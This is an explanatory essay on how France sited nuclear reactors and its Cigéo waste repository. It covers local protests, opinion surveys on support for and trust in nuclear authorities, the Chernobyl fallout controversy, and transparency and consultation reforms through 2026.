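Political scientists have mostly tried to explain why the French movement achieved so little compared with others. Kitschelt compared France, West Germany, Sweden and the United States by how open each political system was to new demands and how able each government was to carry out its plans. Sweden and the United States were open, so opponents lobbied, sued and campaigned in elections. France and West Germany were more closed, and opponents turned more often to confrontation. The French government was strong enough to build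 anyway, while the West German government struggled against its courts and regional governments.

This explains why so much of the French argument took place at fences and barricades. It also explains why the 1981 election mattered so much, since a change of president was one of the few ways outsiders could influence policy. But a national political system cannot explain why two sites in the same country met different fates in the same year. Rucht compared France, West Germany and the United States in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles* (1990) and also found this kind of theory too simple to account for the variety of groups and tactics.

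In *The Atom Besieged* (1982), Dorothy Nelkin and Michael Pollak give the courts a large role in explaining the differences between France and West Germany. German judges were willing to question licences, while French judges usually deferred to the state. Kitschelt thinks they overrate lawsuits, because no appeals court in West Germany or the United States had permanently revoked a nuclear licence by the mid-1980s. That seems a demanding test, since a lawsuit that delays a reactor for three years can make it unaffordable or last until the next election. French opponents couldn't win even a delay in court.

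James Jasper's *Nuclear Politics* (1990) put less weight on protest of any kind. It compared France, Sweden and the United States and argued that struggles inside each government decided the outcome. In France, the engineers who believed in the technology won early, largely before the public entered the debate. Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, notes that doubts about protest's influence persisted because earlier studies had not traced how protest could change policy. He compared 18 countries and found that public opinion, conflict among elites, political institutions and the movement's own goals all affected how far governments cut their nuclear programmes.

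Golfech fits Jasper's argument well, because Socialist regional councillors ignored their own local sections and approved the plant once the party's leaders in Paris had decided. Plogoff is harder for Jasper to explain, because Mitterrand would have had no reason to promise anything without the crowds. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative study of Western Europe, concludes that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change nuclear policy. At Plogoff the protesters also had Mitterrand, a candidate who wanted Breton votes and then won the election.

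### Are quiet sites willing sites?

EDF would probably have chosen differently if it had known how Plogoff would react. In *Site Fights*, Aldrich studied nearly 500 Japanese municipalities and cases in France and the United States, and found that planners deliberately look for communities that are unorganised and likely to give in. When protests arise, agencies turn to expropriation and police, and offer money and public relations campaigns only under pressure. According to the abstract of a related article, which Blattman reproduces, projects are less likely to be completed where civil society is stronger. Some politicians want such facilities in their own districts, so not every host community is a victim.

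The French record fits the first finding, since the government preferred remote, shrinking communes and EDF dropped Erdeven and Ploumoguer after their residents had organised. The tax on nuclear plants fits less well, because every host commune received it whether or not anyone there had protested. The region around Golfech received extra money only after years of resistance, as Aldrich would predict.

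Aldrich's finding means that a lack of protest is weak evidence of consent. Suppose planners consider 100 villages, and most residents oppose a reactor in 60 of them. Half of those 60 have a farmers' union or a committee that can organise a protest, so the planners would see 30 protests and 70 quiet villages. In 30 of the quiet villages, most residents would still be opposed. Building only in quiet villages would therefore reduce the share of unwilling hosts only from 60% to 43%.

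The share would be higher if secrecy kept people from organising. But secrecy can also provoke protest once people find out, and Kitschelt's notes list secretive decisions among local elites as a predictor of protest at individual sites. A secret ballot like the one at Flamanville is a much better test of consent than silence, because voting needs no organisation. West Virginia's quick certification of data centres leaves a county little time to organise.

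Opponents can also fall silent after a defeat. Koopmans and Duyvendak compared surveys from 1978 and 1987 in countries with different nuclear programmes. In each country, they subtracted the share of people who found nuclear power worthwhile from the share who found its risks unacceptable.

| Country | Lead of opponents in 1978 | Lead of opponents in 1987 | Share of the 1974 nuclear plan achieved by 1988 |
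|---|---|---|---|
| France | 2 points | −3 points | 103% |
| West Germany | 11 points | 19 points | 72% |
| Netherlands | 26 points | 27 points | 11% |
| Italy | −24 points | 46 points | 0% |

They conclude that opinion followed policy. Where governments gave up on reactors, people took this as proof that something was wrong with the reactors. In France, opponents who could change nothing adjusted their views to what seemed inevitable. If so, part of the later French support for nuclear power began as acquiescence.

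The evidence for France itself is thin. These surveys usually sample about 1,000 people, so a change from 2 points to −3 could easily be chance. Notably, French opinion barely changed between the two surveys, which were taken before and after the 1986 Chernobyl accident, while opposition grew in most other countries. Reassurance from French officials, or the country's lack of oil and gas, might explain this just as well as resignation does.

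The fall in protest is much clearer. The French movement became marginal soon after the Socialists took office, and even Chernobyl barely revived it. Between 1975 and 1989, anti-nuclear events drew 9,000 participants per million people in France, compared with 26,000 in West Germany. These figures come from Koopmans and Duyvendak, who counted events reported in one national newspaper per country and always used the highest crowd estimate.

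### Counting what protest stopped

The government cancelled four planned reactors at Plogoff and two of the four planned at Golfech, a total of 7,800 MW. These six reactors equal about a tenth of the 58 that EDF built from the 1970s onwards. The 58 include the 56 that EDF (2025) counted in its fleet, excluding the new one at Flamanville, and the two that closed at Fessenheim. Protest also helped to end the plans for Erdeven, Ploumoguer and Le Pellerin, and in 1997 the government dropped Le Carnet, the site that had replaced Le Pellerin.

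These numbers could overstate the effect of protest, because demand fell so far short of the planners' forecasts that EDF might never have built all six. Lower demand also meant lower total output, so France could reach 103% of the nuclear share of electricity in its 1974 plan with only a third of the 170 reactors that planners had once allowed for.

Protest also came late. By August 1981, reactors with a capacity of 21,700 MW were supplying the grid, and the Sénat expected those under construction to bring the total to 35,400 MW by 1985. The slowdown Mitterrand's government announced covered only 1982 and 1983.

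The count could also understate the effect of protest. It omits places that EDF never proposed because it expected opposition, and nobody has a list of those. It also omits how protest changed the rules for later projects. Golfech's regional council had asked for a commission to keep the public informed, and in December 1981 the prime minister encouraged similar commissions at other large energy sites.

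After the vans at Plogoff and Golfech, the public inquiry system had few defenders, and parliament reformed it in 1983. The law is named after Huguette Bouchardeau, a former leader of the PSU, the party that had called for an investigation of the police after Creys-Malville. It had administrative judges, instead of prefects, choose the people who run large inquiries. The commissioners who held sessions in Fouju in 2026 worked under rules that descend from that reform, and they too could only advise.

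## Did the French come to trust those who run and regulate nuclear power?

Pollsters began asking French people about nuclear power in 1977, the year of the march on Creys-Malville. They ask about support, such as whether France should build more plants, and about trust, such as whether people believe what EDF, the regulator or the government tells them. Support has reached record levels since 2021, but trust has risen less. Thirty-six years after the Chernobyl accident, nearly half the public still distrusted the authorities about it.

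Most of the evidence comes from an annual survey called the barometer. IRSN, the state institute of radiation experts, ran it until 2024 and dates its present form to 1990 (IRSN, 2024). Some of its questions are older, and *Assessing the perception of nuclear risk* traces French surveys of nuclear risk back to 1977. The regulator now publishes the barometer, and *Baromètre 2025* (Lutun, 2025) extends the series to November 2024.

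### Support for new plants, from 11% to 50%

Koopmans and Duyvendak compared four countries using the Eurobarometer, the European Commission's opinion survey. In 1987, only France had more supporters of nuclear power than opponents, and the lead was small enough to be chance. This partly supports admirers of the French programme, who claim that France was the only large Western country where supporters outnumbered opponents that year, but the survey doesn't cover the United States.

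Survey results depended heavily on the question. In June 1987, 61% of the French agreed that building the plants had been a good thing, but no more than 24% in either of that year's two surveys agreed that France should keep building them. People could be glad of the plants they had and not want more, which was reasonable when EDF already had more reactors than it needed.

In Lutun's series, support for new plants stayed at or below 32% from 1977 to 1991, while EDF was building most of its fleet, and opponents outnumbered supporters in every survey. By 1999 only 11% wanted more plants and 64% did not. The government had majority support for the plants it had already built, but not for building more.

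Pollsters did not ask this question between 2000 and 2019, so it cannot show how trust changed after the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011. Answers to other questions show that the accident alarmed people. That year, 70% thought an accident on the same scale could happen in France, and 40% said Fukushima had changed their view of French plants, according to El Jammal and Rollinger (2021), in *Plus de 30 ans du Baromètre IRSN*. The share who named nuclear plants as the activity most likely to cause a disaster in France rose from 32% in 2010 to 45% in 2011, then fell to 39% in 2012.

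Support recovered quickly after 2020. The barometer used the same method throughout these five surveys.

| Survey, each November | France should keep building plants | Trust the authorities to protect people from nuclear plants | Would live near a nuclear plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 29% | 29% | 16% |
| 2021 | 44% | 33% | 19% |
| 2022 | 50% | 35% | 20% |
| 2023 | 49% | 42% | 22% |
| 2024 | 48% | 43% | 23% |

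The largest jump, 15 points, came before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Gas and electricity prices were already climbing in autumn 2021, and on 9 November President Macron announced that France would build reactors again. The war and the further rise in prices, which IRSN (2023) mentions alongside its results, can account for at most the next six points. The 2022 figure of 50% was more than double the long-run average, according to Echo du Mardi's *Les Français plus que jamais favorables à l'énergie nucléaire* (2023).

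In 2022 EDF shut several reactors to look for cracks in their pipes, and the fleet produced less electricity than in any year since the late 1980s. Support for nuclear power still peaked that year, presumably because people were thinking about Russian gas and their energy bills.

*Les Français et le nucléaire*, an Ipsos BVA survey for the French nuclear fuel company Orano, found the same enthusiasm. In interviews from November 2025, published in March 2026, 61% called nuclear power an asset for France and 6% called it a handicap, compared with 47% and 34% in 2019. Ipsos interviewed people by telephone in 2019 and online afterwards, and the share answering "neither" doubled when the method changed, so some of the fall in opposition may come from that change. When Ipsos asked which arguments for nuclear power were most convincing, 57% chose energy independence and only 18% chose the safety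 of regularly inspected plants.

Far fewer people say they would agree to live near a plant. The share was 24% in 1990, when the barometer began, and a recent rise has only brought it back to about that level, at 23% in 2024.

### The cloud that was supposed to stop at the border

A reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded on 26 April 1986. Within days the wind carried radioactive dust over France, and rain brought much of it down in the east and in Corsica. West German authorities restricted sales of milk and leafy vegetables and advised parents to keep children out of sandpits, but French authorities took almost no such measures.

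The Central Service for Protection against Ionising Radiation (SCPRI) controlled the official measurements. Its head, Pierre Pellerin, reported that radioactivity had risen but posed no danger to health. On 30 April a television weather presenter said that high pressure was protecting the country and showed a stop sign at the border on her map. On 6 May the agriculture ministry announced that distance had spared French territory from the fallout entirely. The claim was false, and by 12 May the newspaper Libération had accused the authorities of a "radioactive lie".

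Pellerin never said that the Chernobyl cloud had stopped at the border, although many people remember him saying so. French courts convicted a Green politician, Noël Mamère, of defaming him, but in 2006 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that the conviction had violated Mamère's freedom of speech. Thyroid patients brought a criminal complaint in 2001, and a Paris appeal court ended the case ten years later without a trial. Official studies have concluded that the doses in France were too low to produce a detectable rise in cancer. If so, Pellerin was broadly right about the danger, but people still had good reason to be angry, because they had no way to check what he told them.

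Some of them began measuring the fallout themselves. In 1986 Michèle Rivasi, a science teacher, and others in the Drôme, in the south-east, founded a laboratory called CRIIRAD. Another group founded ACRO in Normandy, where the La Hague plant reprocesses spent fuel. Both tested soil, food and plants and published the results, which made it much harder for any one office to control what the public knew. French writers call this independent monitoring counter-expertise. State experts later produced new maps of the 1986 fallout, with much higher figures for the east than the SCPRI had given.

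Distrust over the Chernobyl fallout has lasted for decades. In 2011, 25 years after the accident, 69% of the French did not trust the authorities to protect people from the fallout, and 11% did. When pollsters last asked, in 2022, 48% did not and 18% did, and many of those answering had been born after the accident. The public has also judged the fallout more harshly than professionals have. In slides from the *Baromètre IRSN*, El Jammal (2012) reported that 53% of the public judged the risk from the fallout in France severely, against 18% of people working in institutions.

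### New rights to information, but no veto

The state responded slowly, through several laws. The Assemblée nationale traces the overhaul of nuclear safety control to Chernobyl and to the health scandals of the 1990s. The changes gave people more information and more chances to speak, but did not change who had the power to choose sites.

Local information committees came first. They bring together councillors, environmental groups, trade unions and independent experts to question the operator of a nuclear plant. The prime minister encouraged them in 1981, after the fight over Golfech, but they had no firm legal status for 25 years.

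A 1995 law created the CNDP, partly because protests against a high-speed railway to Marseille had shown that public inquiries opened only after the developer had settled the route. A CNDP debate takes place earlier and lasts several months, and anyone may ask whether the country needs the project. The commission reports what people said but does not recommend for or against the project. The developer must then announce publicly whether it will go ahead and with what changes.

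The most important reform was the transparency and nuclear safety act of June 2006. Safety inspectors had worked inside government ministries, at first the industry ministry, which was also promoting nuclear power. The act moved them to an independent Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN), run by five commissioners whom the government could not dismiss for unwelcome decisions. It also gave everyone the right to request safety information directly from nuclear operators, required a local information committee around each major site, and set up a national committee on transparency. In a joint statement, ANCCLI (2026), the association of the local committees, described the change as a move from public relations to a right.

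Trust did not rise after the reforms, at least for the first twelve years. In Lutun's series, 36% trusted the authorities to protect people from nuclear plants in 2007, the year after the act. In July 2008 uranium leaked from a site at Tricastin, in the Rhône valley, and that autumn the figure was 28%. It fell to 24% after Fukushima and was back up to 32% in 2018. The reforms may have prevented a larger fall, since nobody knows how the French would have reacted to Fukushima if the SCPRI had still been in charge.

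Parliament changed the system again in May 2024, when it voted to merge the ASN with IRSN, the institute that supplied its technical advice. The new regulator, the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR), began work in January 2025. Supporters wanted quicker decisions for the new reactors. Many IRSN staff objected because, as a separate institute, IRSN could publish advice the regulator might not welcome. In November 2024, weeks before the merger took effect, 61% of people had never heard of it.

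### Who people believe

Respondents to the barometer also judge whether each body is competent and whether it is a trustworthy source of information on nuclear power. These questions come closest to asking whether the authorities tell the truth. In summer 2025 the department around Bordeaux ran an online survey about the Blayais plant. The results appear in *Lettre info #22* (2026), the newsletter of the plant's local information committee, CLIN du Blayais.

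| | Competent, France, 2024 | Trustworthy source, France, 2024 | Trusted, Blayais survey, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | 71% | 63% | 50% |
| EDF | 61% | 50% | 40% |
| Local information committees | 31% | 35% | 39% |
| Environmental groups | 34% | 32% | 29% |
| Government | 29% | 21% | 40% (prefecture) |

Three times as many people in France believe the regulator as believe the government, although the government chose the reactor sites and still makes the large decisions. Even fewer trust politicians as a class. Only 13% consider them a trustworthy source on nuclear power, and 70% do not.

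In the poll, 62% called the ASNR, which did not yet exist, a trustworthy source. Some respondents were probably judging its name or its two predecessors. A high score for a regulator may therefore be weak evidence of how it has behaved.

ASNR (2025) reports that 64% of the French think operators take every precaution to keep the plants safe, the highest figure since the series began in 2007. But the figure rose from 41% in 2018 to 63% in 2019, when pollsters replaced the middle answer, "perhaps agree", with "neither agree nor disagree", and has barely changed since. People who had been choosing "perhaps agree" may have switched to "agree".

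In a survey of 220 people around Blayais, four-fifths of whom lived in the zone covered by the plant's emergency plan, 65% had no doubt that the plant was safe, almost the same as in the national survey. Yet only half trusted the regulator, and nearly half were dissatisfied with the information it gave them. The sample was small, and people who chose to respond may have stronger views than their neighbours, so the survey cannot show that locals trust the regulator less than other people do. It does show that people can believe a plant is safe and still doubt those who supervise it.

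Florion Guillaud, a member of the Blayais committee, thinks that years without a serious incident have made the plant part of the landscape, so residents take little interest in it. He also says that people mistake the committee for a branch of EDF or the state, or for a campaign group. Journalists turned to committees like his for answers after the 1999 storm, which flooded part of the plant, and after the Fukushima accident.

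### The debate at Penly

The state had a chance to use its new procedures in October 2022, when the CNDP opened a debate on six new reactors, starting with a pair at Penly, on the Normandy coast. Macron had announced the programme that February, so people were debating a decision the president had already made. Similarly, Parliament had endorsed a new type of reactor in July 2005, three months before the debate on building the first one at Flamanville.

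The government went further this time. Six days after the Penly debate opened, ministers adopted a bill to speed up the construction of reactors near existing nuclear sites. The bill exempted these reactors from the ordinary building permit and let some construction begin before the operator had its reactor licence. In January 2023, with a month of the debate left, the Senate amended the bill to remove the legal limit on nuclear power's share of French electricity, although that share was one of the subjects the public had come to discuss. The bill became law that June.

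In the government's defence, the bill mostly concerned procedure and did not authorise any particular reactor, France was short of electricity that winter, and elected senators may amend a law whenever they like. But people who had spent an evening at a public meeting could fairly ask what it was for. Mouvement Utopia (2025), a campaigning group opposed to the relaunch, quotes the commission that ran the debate as warning of a real risk of more radical conflicts and growing distrust towards public officials.

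National surveys do not show a loss of trust. Trust in the authorities over nuclear plants rose from 35% in November 2022 to 42% a year later, the period in which parliament passed the fast-track law. Most people had probably not followed the public debate. Those who took part had the most reason to feel cheated, and they were also likely to attend the next debate or boycott it. A national sample includes too few of them to show whether they lost trust.

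### When mistrust is useful

Lehtonen, Prades and colleagues argue that institutions become worth trusting partly because some people distrust them, so a government that wants to build need not treat all distrust as damage to repair. People who completely trust an operator stop checking on it, which gives the operator less reason to be careful. Where citizens' groups, journalists and local committees expect to find mistakes, they will probably find more of them, and officials who know this will take more care.

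The best French example comes from La Hague, where in 1997 the epidemiologist Jean-François Viel reported a possible link between childhood leukaemia near the reprocessing plant and time spent on local beaches. The government formed a group of industry scientists, state experts and critics, including ACRO. The group collected hundreds of thousands of measurements and reconstructed the plant's past discharges. In 1999 it concluded that the discharges were very unlikely to explain the cases. ACRO recorded its reservations, and the calculations were better because people who doubted the operator had checked them. An official denial like the one in 1986 would have persuaded far fewer people, even if it had reached the same conclusion.

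This kind of vigilance takes money and time. Guillaud says that the Blayais committee needs professional help to reach the public and that neither the department nor the state seems able to pay for it. Nationally, 92% of people think that a body bringing together experts, councillors, industry and citizens would be useful for managing risks. Yet only 52% would go to meetings about a hazardous site near their home, and 34% cannot say whether they trust the existing local committees. A committee that few people attend may serve mainly to make the operator look open.

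The barometer can't distinguish useful vigilance from a refusal to believe anything. A respondent who ticks "no trust" may read every inspection report or may have given up on officials in 1986.

### How much can imposed siting explain?

The government chose most reactor sites between 1974 and 1981, so those decisions alone cannot explain why support fell to 11% in 1999 and then quadrupled, or why trust dropped in 2011 and recovered in 2012. Something that changed in those years must also have affected opinion.

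Energy prices and fear of dependence on Russia are the most likely causes of the recent rise in support. Germany provides a rough check. Its government had given up reactors in the face of protest and was about to close the last three, yet in August 2022 a poll for the broadcaster ARD found only 15% in favour of closing them on schedule. Opinion moved towards nuclear power both in a country that had yielded to local resistance and in one that had overridden it. The French siting method did help indirectly, because it left France with a large fleet of reactors that people valued when gas became expensive. The state might have built a fleet of similar size with more consent, but nobody can test that now.

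The French trust the authorities more about nuclear plants than about most other hazards, the opposite of what we would expect if forcing reactors on villages had damaged trust across the country. In November 2024, 43% trusted them about nuclear plants, second only to medical X-rays among 24 risks and level with artificial intelligence, which pollsters had added that year. The average was 32%. IRSN's *Baromètre 2022* (2023) also found more trust in the handling of nuclear activities than of chemical ones, although no equivalent of the Messmer plan had imposed chemical works on villages. The recent rise in trust seems to be general, since trust over chemical plants went from 25% to 32% between 2022 and 2023, the same gain as for nuclear plants.

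Secrecy has had a clearer effect on trust. In 2022, 35% of the French trusted the authorities on nuclear plants, but 18% trusted them on the Chernobyl fallout. Both questions concern radiation and the same state, and the main difference is that officials had misled the public about the fallout. Fukushima, a far more recent disaster that involved no French deception, lowered trust by seven points, but trust recovered within a year. The disaster still revived the old suspicion, since 52% thought in 2011 that someone was hiding the truth about its consequences in France.

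Secrecy and imposed siting can't be fully separated, however. The "technical dialogue" among EDF, the Atomic Energy Commission and the ministries kept villagers out of siting decisions and the public as a whole out of safety decisions. Officials who had never had to explain reactors to the people living nearby were poorly prepared to explain the radioactive cloud of May 1986. But the SCPRI belonged to the health ministry and had no part in choosing sites, and governments that consulted more about reactors also gave confusing advice that month. Imposed siting probably contributed to the habit of secrecy that did the lasting damage to trust, but the surveys can't show how much.

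The national figures also can't show what happened in the villages. The barometer's sample is about 2,000 people, or roughly one adult in 25,000. The 19 communes that host nuclear power stations have fewer than 60,000 inhabitants in total, so a typical survey would include about two of their residents and probably nobody from Golfech. The national figures would look the same whether or not the vans and riot police of 1979 permanently turned people there against the state.

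A better test may be coming. According to the anti-nuclear federation Réseau Sortir du nucléaire's *8 nouveaux réacteurs EPR2*, the state has named four sites for eight more reactors: Blayais, Chinon, Nogent-sur-Seine and Creys-Malville. Golfech asked for a pair but is not on the list. Three of the four sites have working reactors that bring in taxes. The reactor at Creys-Malville is closed, and the site is remembered for the march on which Vital Michalon died.

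## Why could France impose reactors but not nuclear waste drilling?

France built its first reactors before deciding where to put their waste. The most dangerous waste makes up only 3% of the country's radioactive waste by volume but holds 99% of the radioactivity. Amblard and Salmon (2026) admit in *L’évaluation de la demande d’autorisation de création (DAC) de Cigéo* that nobody had originally thought the nuclear programme through to its end. They wrote for parliament's technology assessment office, Amblard as a deputy on leave from the reactor builder Framatome and Salmon as a Green senator.

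In 1979 the government gave the problem to Andra, a new waste agency inside the Atomic Energy Commission, which had developed French nuclear technology. Andra's engineers wanted to bury the waste several hundred metres down in stable rock so that later generations would not have to guard it. They looked for a site much as EDF had looked for reactor sites, and the government had to stop them three years after they started.

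### Drilling in four departments

From 1987 Andra investigated four areas chosen for their geology: clay in the Aisne, salt in the Ain, granite in Deux-Sèvres and schist in Maine-et-Loire. The communes in these areas could not refuse. Residents asked why their home should become "France's nuclear wastebasket". Farmers and local politicians joined the opposition, and protesters obstructed the work and clashed with police.

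In February 1990 the prime minister, Michel Rocard, suspended the investigations in the four areas, none of which has since received a laboratory or a repository. When residents of Plogoff drove off EDF's drilling engineers, the state had returned with gendarmes. This time it changed the law, which took until the end of 1991.

### What the 1991 law changed

Parliament's technology assessment office consulted the people involved, and nearly all the text of the new law came out of its work. The law of 30 December 1991 takes its usual name from Christian Bataille, the Socialist deputy who led that work. It stopped treating deep burial as the only answer and gave researchers 15 years to study three options:

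- separating the longest-lived elements from the waste and turning them into shorter-lived ones in a reactor, which is called transmutation
- storing the waste for a long time at or near the surface
- burying it deep underground, which Andra would study in underground laboratories

The law also made Andra independent of the waste producers and set up a board of scientists to review the research. Areas that hosted a laboratory would receive payments and a local committee with the right to question Andra. But communes still had no veto, so the law moved them from information to consultation on the ladder of consent.

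### Why opponents wanted to be able to take the waste back

Until the late 1980s, French nuclear experts considered irreversible burial the best solution because a sealed repository needs no maintenance. Irreversibility was one of opponents' main objections. If the canisters leaked, or if someone found a better treatment, nobody could get the waste out. Opponents preferred to keep the waste near the surface at existing nuclear sites, where people could inspect and move it.

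IRSN, the state's radiation institute, argued against surface storage in 2013 because a store is safe only while somebody repairs it, and nobody can promise that society will still do so in several centuries. Supporters of burial trusted the rock more than they trusted future institutions, while opponents doubted that today's experts understood the rock well enough to make an irreversible decision.

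Reversibility was meant to satisfy both. A Socialist member of parliament demanded it in January 1990, and the government made it a condition in 1998. A 2006 law required any repository to remain reversible for at least 100 years. Under the definition in a 2016 law, operators must be able to retrieve the waste packages, and later generations must be able to stop or change the project at set stages. Andra's engineers at first saw reversibility as a political constraint on a technical design. It later became one of their best arguments for starting, since a reversible project can go ahead while some questions are still open.

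Critics answer that reversibility only postpones the problem, because someone will eventually have to decide whether to seal the tunnels. They can also point to StocaMine, a store for toxic but non-radioactive waste that opened in 1999 in an old potash mine in Alsace. Some of those involved encouraged the public to think the storage was temporary. The operators accepted forbidden waste, and a fire in 2002 ended deliveries. Their records were poor, containers deteriorated and the galleries were slowly closing in, so nobody could guarantee that the waste could be removed. Amblard and Salmon call StocaMine a fiasco that rightly keeps the public alert, though they conclude that the nuclear project avoids its mistakes.

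### How Bure became the only candidate

In the 1990s the search moved to places attracted partly by the payments, including clay near the Marcoule nuclear centre in the Gard, granite at La Chapelle-Bâton in the Vienne, and clay on the border between the Meuse and the Haute-Marne, in the north-east. In 1998 the government chose the north-eastern site for a laboratory, at Bure, a village of fewer than 100 people.

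Andra dropped the Vienne site because it doubted that the granite could contain the waste, and local opposition helped end the search elsewhere. In 2000 three government envoys toured other granite areas to look for a second laboratory site, but met so much hostility that the government gave up. Amblard and Salmon call the failure to test granite in France an unkept promise of the 1990s, but add that France could learn from Swedish research on granite.

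People near Bure had agreed to a laboratory after officials told them that there would be several, and that accepting one would not mean accepting a repository. But with only one laboratory, any French repository would almost certainly end up next to it. Bure's region had no nuclear industry and had been losing people and jobs since the 1970s, much like the communes that received reactors.

### The option that parliament dropped in 2006

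The 15 years of research ended with a debate under the CNDP in 2005 and 2006. Many participants, most of them from civil society, wanted long-term storage near the surface to remain an option, because technology might improve and even make the waste useful. Critics of burial praised the debate and the CNDP's work as an independent referee.

Parliament then left that option out. The law of June 2006 made reversible deep disposal the reference solution and told Andra to apply for a licence. People who had taken part in the debate, which even its critics respected, saw its most distinctive proposal dropped within months, and nobody had shown them that it was unworkable. The choice may still have been right. In March 2026 an official committee set up to debate the alternatives found none realistic, and recommended against delaying the repository while research into them continued.

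### Blocked hearings and a pilot phase

In 2010 the government approved Andra's proposal for Cigéo, an underground repository near Bure, and in May 2013 the CNDP opened the compulsory debate on it. Opponents shouted down the first meetings. The commission cancelled the rest and held online discussions among experts instead, although the debate was meant to involve local people.

To save something from the process, the CNDP organised a citizens' conference in early 2014. A panel of 17 people heard evidence and proposed that Cigéo start with a pilot phase of at least five years, an idea IRSN supported. The panel wanted the pilot's results to inform the decision on whether to build the repository, but Andra made the pilot the first stage of a repository that would already be licensed.

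The law of July 2016 wrote the pilot phase into the project but removed the requirement that parliament pass a law on a repository before the government could license it. The government can now issue the licence by decree, and parliament votes only after the pilot phase.

The project then moved through the procedure that EDF had used for reactors. Andra asked for a declaration of public utility in 2020, a six-week inquiry in 2021 ended in a favourable opinion, and the prime minister signed the declaration in July 2022. Opponents challenged the declaration in court. In October 2023, the Constitutional Council held that lawmakers must take care that present choices do not compromise future generations' ability to meet their own needs, but found that the rules on reversibility met this requirement. In December, the Conseil d'État rejected the opponents' challenge.

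### Where the project stands in late 2026

Cigéo still has no licence, though Andra applied for one in January 2023. The regulator, ASNR, gave its formal opinion nearly three years later in *Avis n° 2025-AV-016* (2025). One of its commissioners told a parliamentary hearing, recorded by the Assemblée nationale, that the file was ready for a public inquiry but that Andra would have to add more at later stages. ASNR has not yet decided whether Cigéo can take the 18% of its planned inventory that is set in bitumen, which can burn.

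The inquiry ran from 18 May to 16 July 2026 and drew 3,166 contributions, according to nuclear-news' *Cigéo Nuclear Waste Project Receives Favorable Opinion With Two Reservations* (2026). The commissioners approved the project but wanted parliament to have more control over the pilot phase and the reviews of reversibility. Under French rules, an opinion counts as unfavourable if the developer or the state does not meet such reservations, but the government can proceed even then. The official cost estimate is €33.36 billion, which the waste producers will pay, according to Yaktu's *Cigéo reçoit un avis favorable, mais pas encore l’autorisation de création* (2026).

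If the government grants the licence, several decisions will remain. The dates are those given by Amblard and Salmon.

| When | What remains to be decided | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 at the earliest | Licence to create the repository | The government, by decree |
| Around 2050 | Permission to bring in the first radioactive packages | The regulator |
| Around 2060 | Conditions for continuing after the pilot phase | Parliament, by law |
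| Around 2150 | Final closure | Parliament, by law |

The communes around Bure do not appear in the last column. The regulator began consulting local authorities in late 2025, but the consultation was advisory, as consultation had been for reactors in the 1970s. By contrast, Finland and Sweden required the host municipality's approval, and the Finnish repository received permission to operate on 22 October 2026, according to Andra's *Finlande : l'autorisation d'exploiter le stockage géologique profond, une première mondiale* (2026).

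### Why waste was harder to impose than reactors

The state built reactors at most of its chosen sites within about a decade, while its first four waste sites all failed and the fifth, Cigéo, is still unlicensed after 28 years. The difference was smaller than it first looks, because the state lost at Plogoff, a planned reactor site, and may soon license Cigéo over persistent local opposition.

One explanation is money. A reactor brought its village annual taxes, a workforce and customers for local shops. A drilling rig in 1987 brought none of these, and the repository that might follow would employ far fewer people than a reactor and raise more fear. The reactor at Civaux, in the Vienne, supports this explanation. EDF began building it in 1988, in the middle of Andra's investigations, and faced no revolt on the same scale. The state could still build nuclear facilities in the countryside,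 but only where they brought an income.

The payments introduced in 1991 were a test of this explanation, with mixed results. They helped attract candidates, and most mayors, departmental leaders, trade unions and business groups around Bure now support Cigéo. But opponents call the money a bribe, and when officials enlarged the area that qualified, the communes closest to the site complained that they should come first. The nuclear companies worry that local politicians may prefer to keep the project in preparation forever, since they already receive the money without the waste. Reactor hosts had no such reason to delay, because most of the tax came only once the plant was running. The repository's taxes are still unsettled, and the inquiry commission recommended in 2026 that the state set them before signing the licence.

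Distrust probably mattered more for waste than for reactors, because residents have much less chance to check a repository for themselves. Andra's crews arrived the year after officials had misled the public about the Chernobyl fallout, and the agency belonged to the same Atomic Energy Commission that had helped write reactor safety rules in private. Andra's models predict that the dose to an adult living near the Cigéo repository would peak in 710,000 years at 0.00052 millisieverts a year, about 1,900 times below the legal limit for the public. No resident will ever be able to check that forecast, while someone living beside a reactor can at least see whether it runs for 40 years without an accident. Distrust cannot be the whole explanation, though, since the Civaux reactors went ahead in the same years.

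The method was old, but conditions had changed. By 1987 mayors had their own authority over building permits, inquiries had stricter rules, and independent laboratories were publishing their own measurements. Rocard led a minority government, and the Greens had just won more than 10% of the vote in the European election of June 1989. The press had also become more suspicious. *Healthy mistrust or complacent confidence?* (Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues, 2021) compared reporting on nuclear waste from 2005 to 2018 and found that Le Monde acted as a sceptical watchdog, while Finland's leading newspaper mostly repeated the confidence of government and industry. The study covers a period long after the drillings, so it supports this explanation only indirectly.

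The lack of urgency may explain the government's retreat on waste drilling better than anything about the protesters. In 1974 each year without new reactors meant another year of expensive imported oil, so ministers had a strong reason to override objections. Waste disposal could be postponed, because the most radioactive waste needs several decades to cool. Orano already stores it at La Hague, and the first of it would not go into Cigéo until about 2080. Some people in the 1970s and 1980s argued openly that the yearly volumes were too small to justify any hurry. Rocard could stop the drilling with almost no effect on the electricity supply, while Messmer's government would have had to give up its energy policy to stop the reactors.

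These explanations support one another. In 1987, people faced a proposal that brought no income, that they could not check, and that came from officials they had just learned to doubt. Ministers had little to lose by giving in. We cannot tell from a handful of cases in one country how much each explanation mattered. However, Civaux and the lack of urgency suggest that the state's retreat on waste does not prove it had exhausted its authority over nuclear projects in general.

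### Did participation repair trust?

By 2013 the CNDP considered it urgent to restore trust between citizens and the people behind Cigéo. The CNDP's *Concertation sur le projet CIGEO de stockage géologique des déchets radioactifs HA/MA-VL* (2026), written by the independent guarantors who oversaw Andra's consultations, finds the same need. It describes fatigue and resignation among people who had taken part for years and felt that no one had really taken their views into account.

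Local opposition groups have stopped attending official debates. They demonstrate instead, and some have occupied a disused railway station at Luméville, on the planned route to the site. In August 2026 opponents held a festival about 15 km from Bure under special security orders from the prefect, as nuclear-news' *We will not capitulate* (2026) reported. In *Trust, mistrust and distrust as blind spots of Social Licence to Operate*, Lehtonen, Kojo and colleagues (2021) distinguish mistrustful people, who have doubts but still think the other side might prove trustworthy, from distrustful people, who have given up that hope. The groups that questioned Andra in the 2005–06 debate were mistrustful. By leaving the meetings, the local groups around Bure have behaved as if they distrust the process itself.

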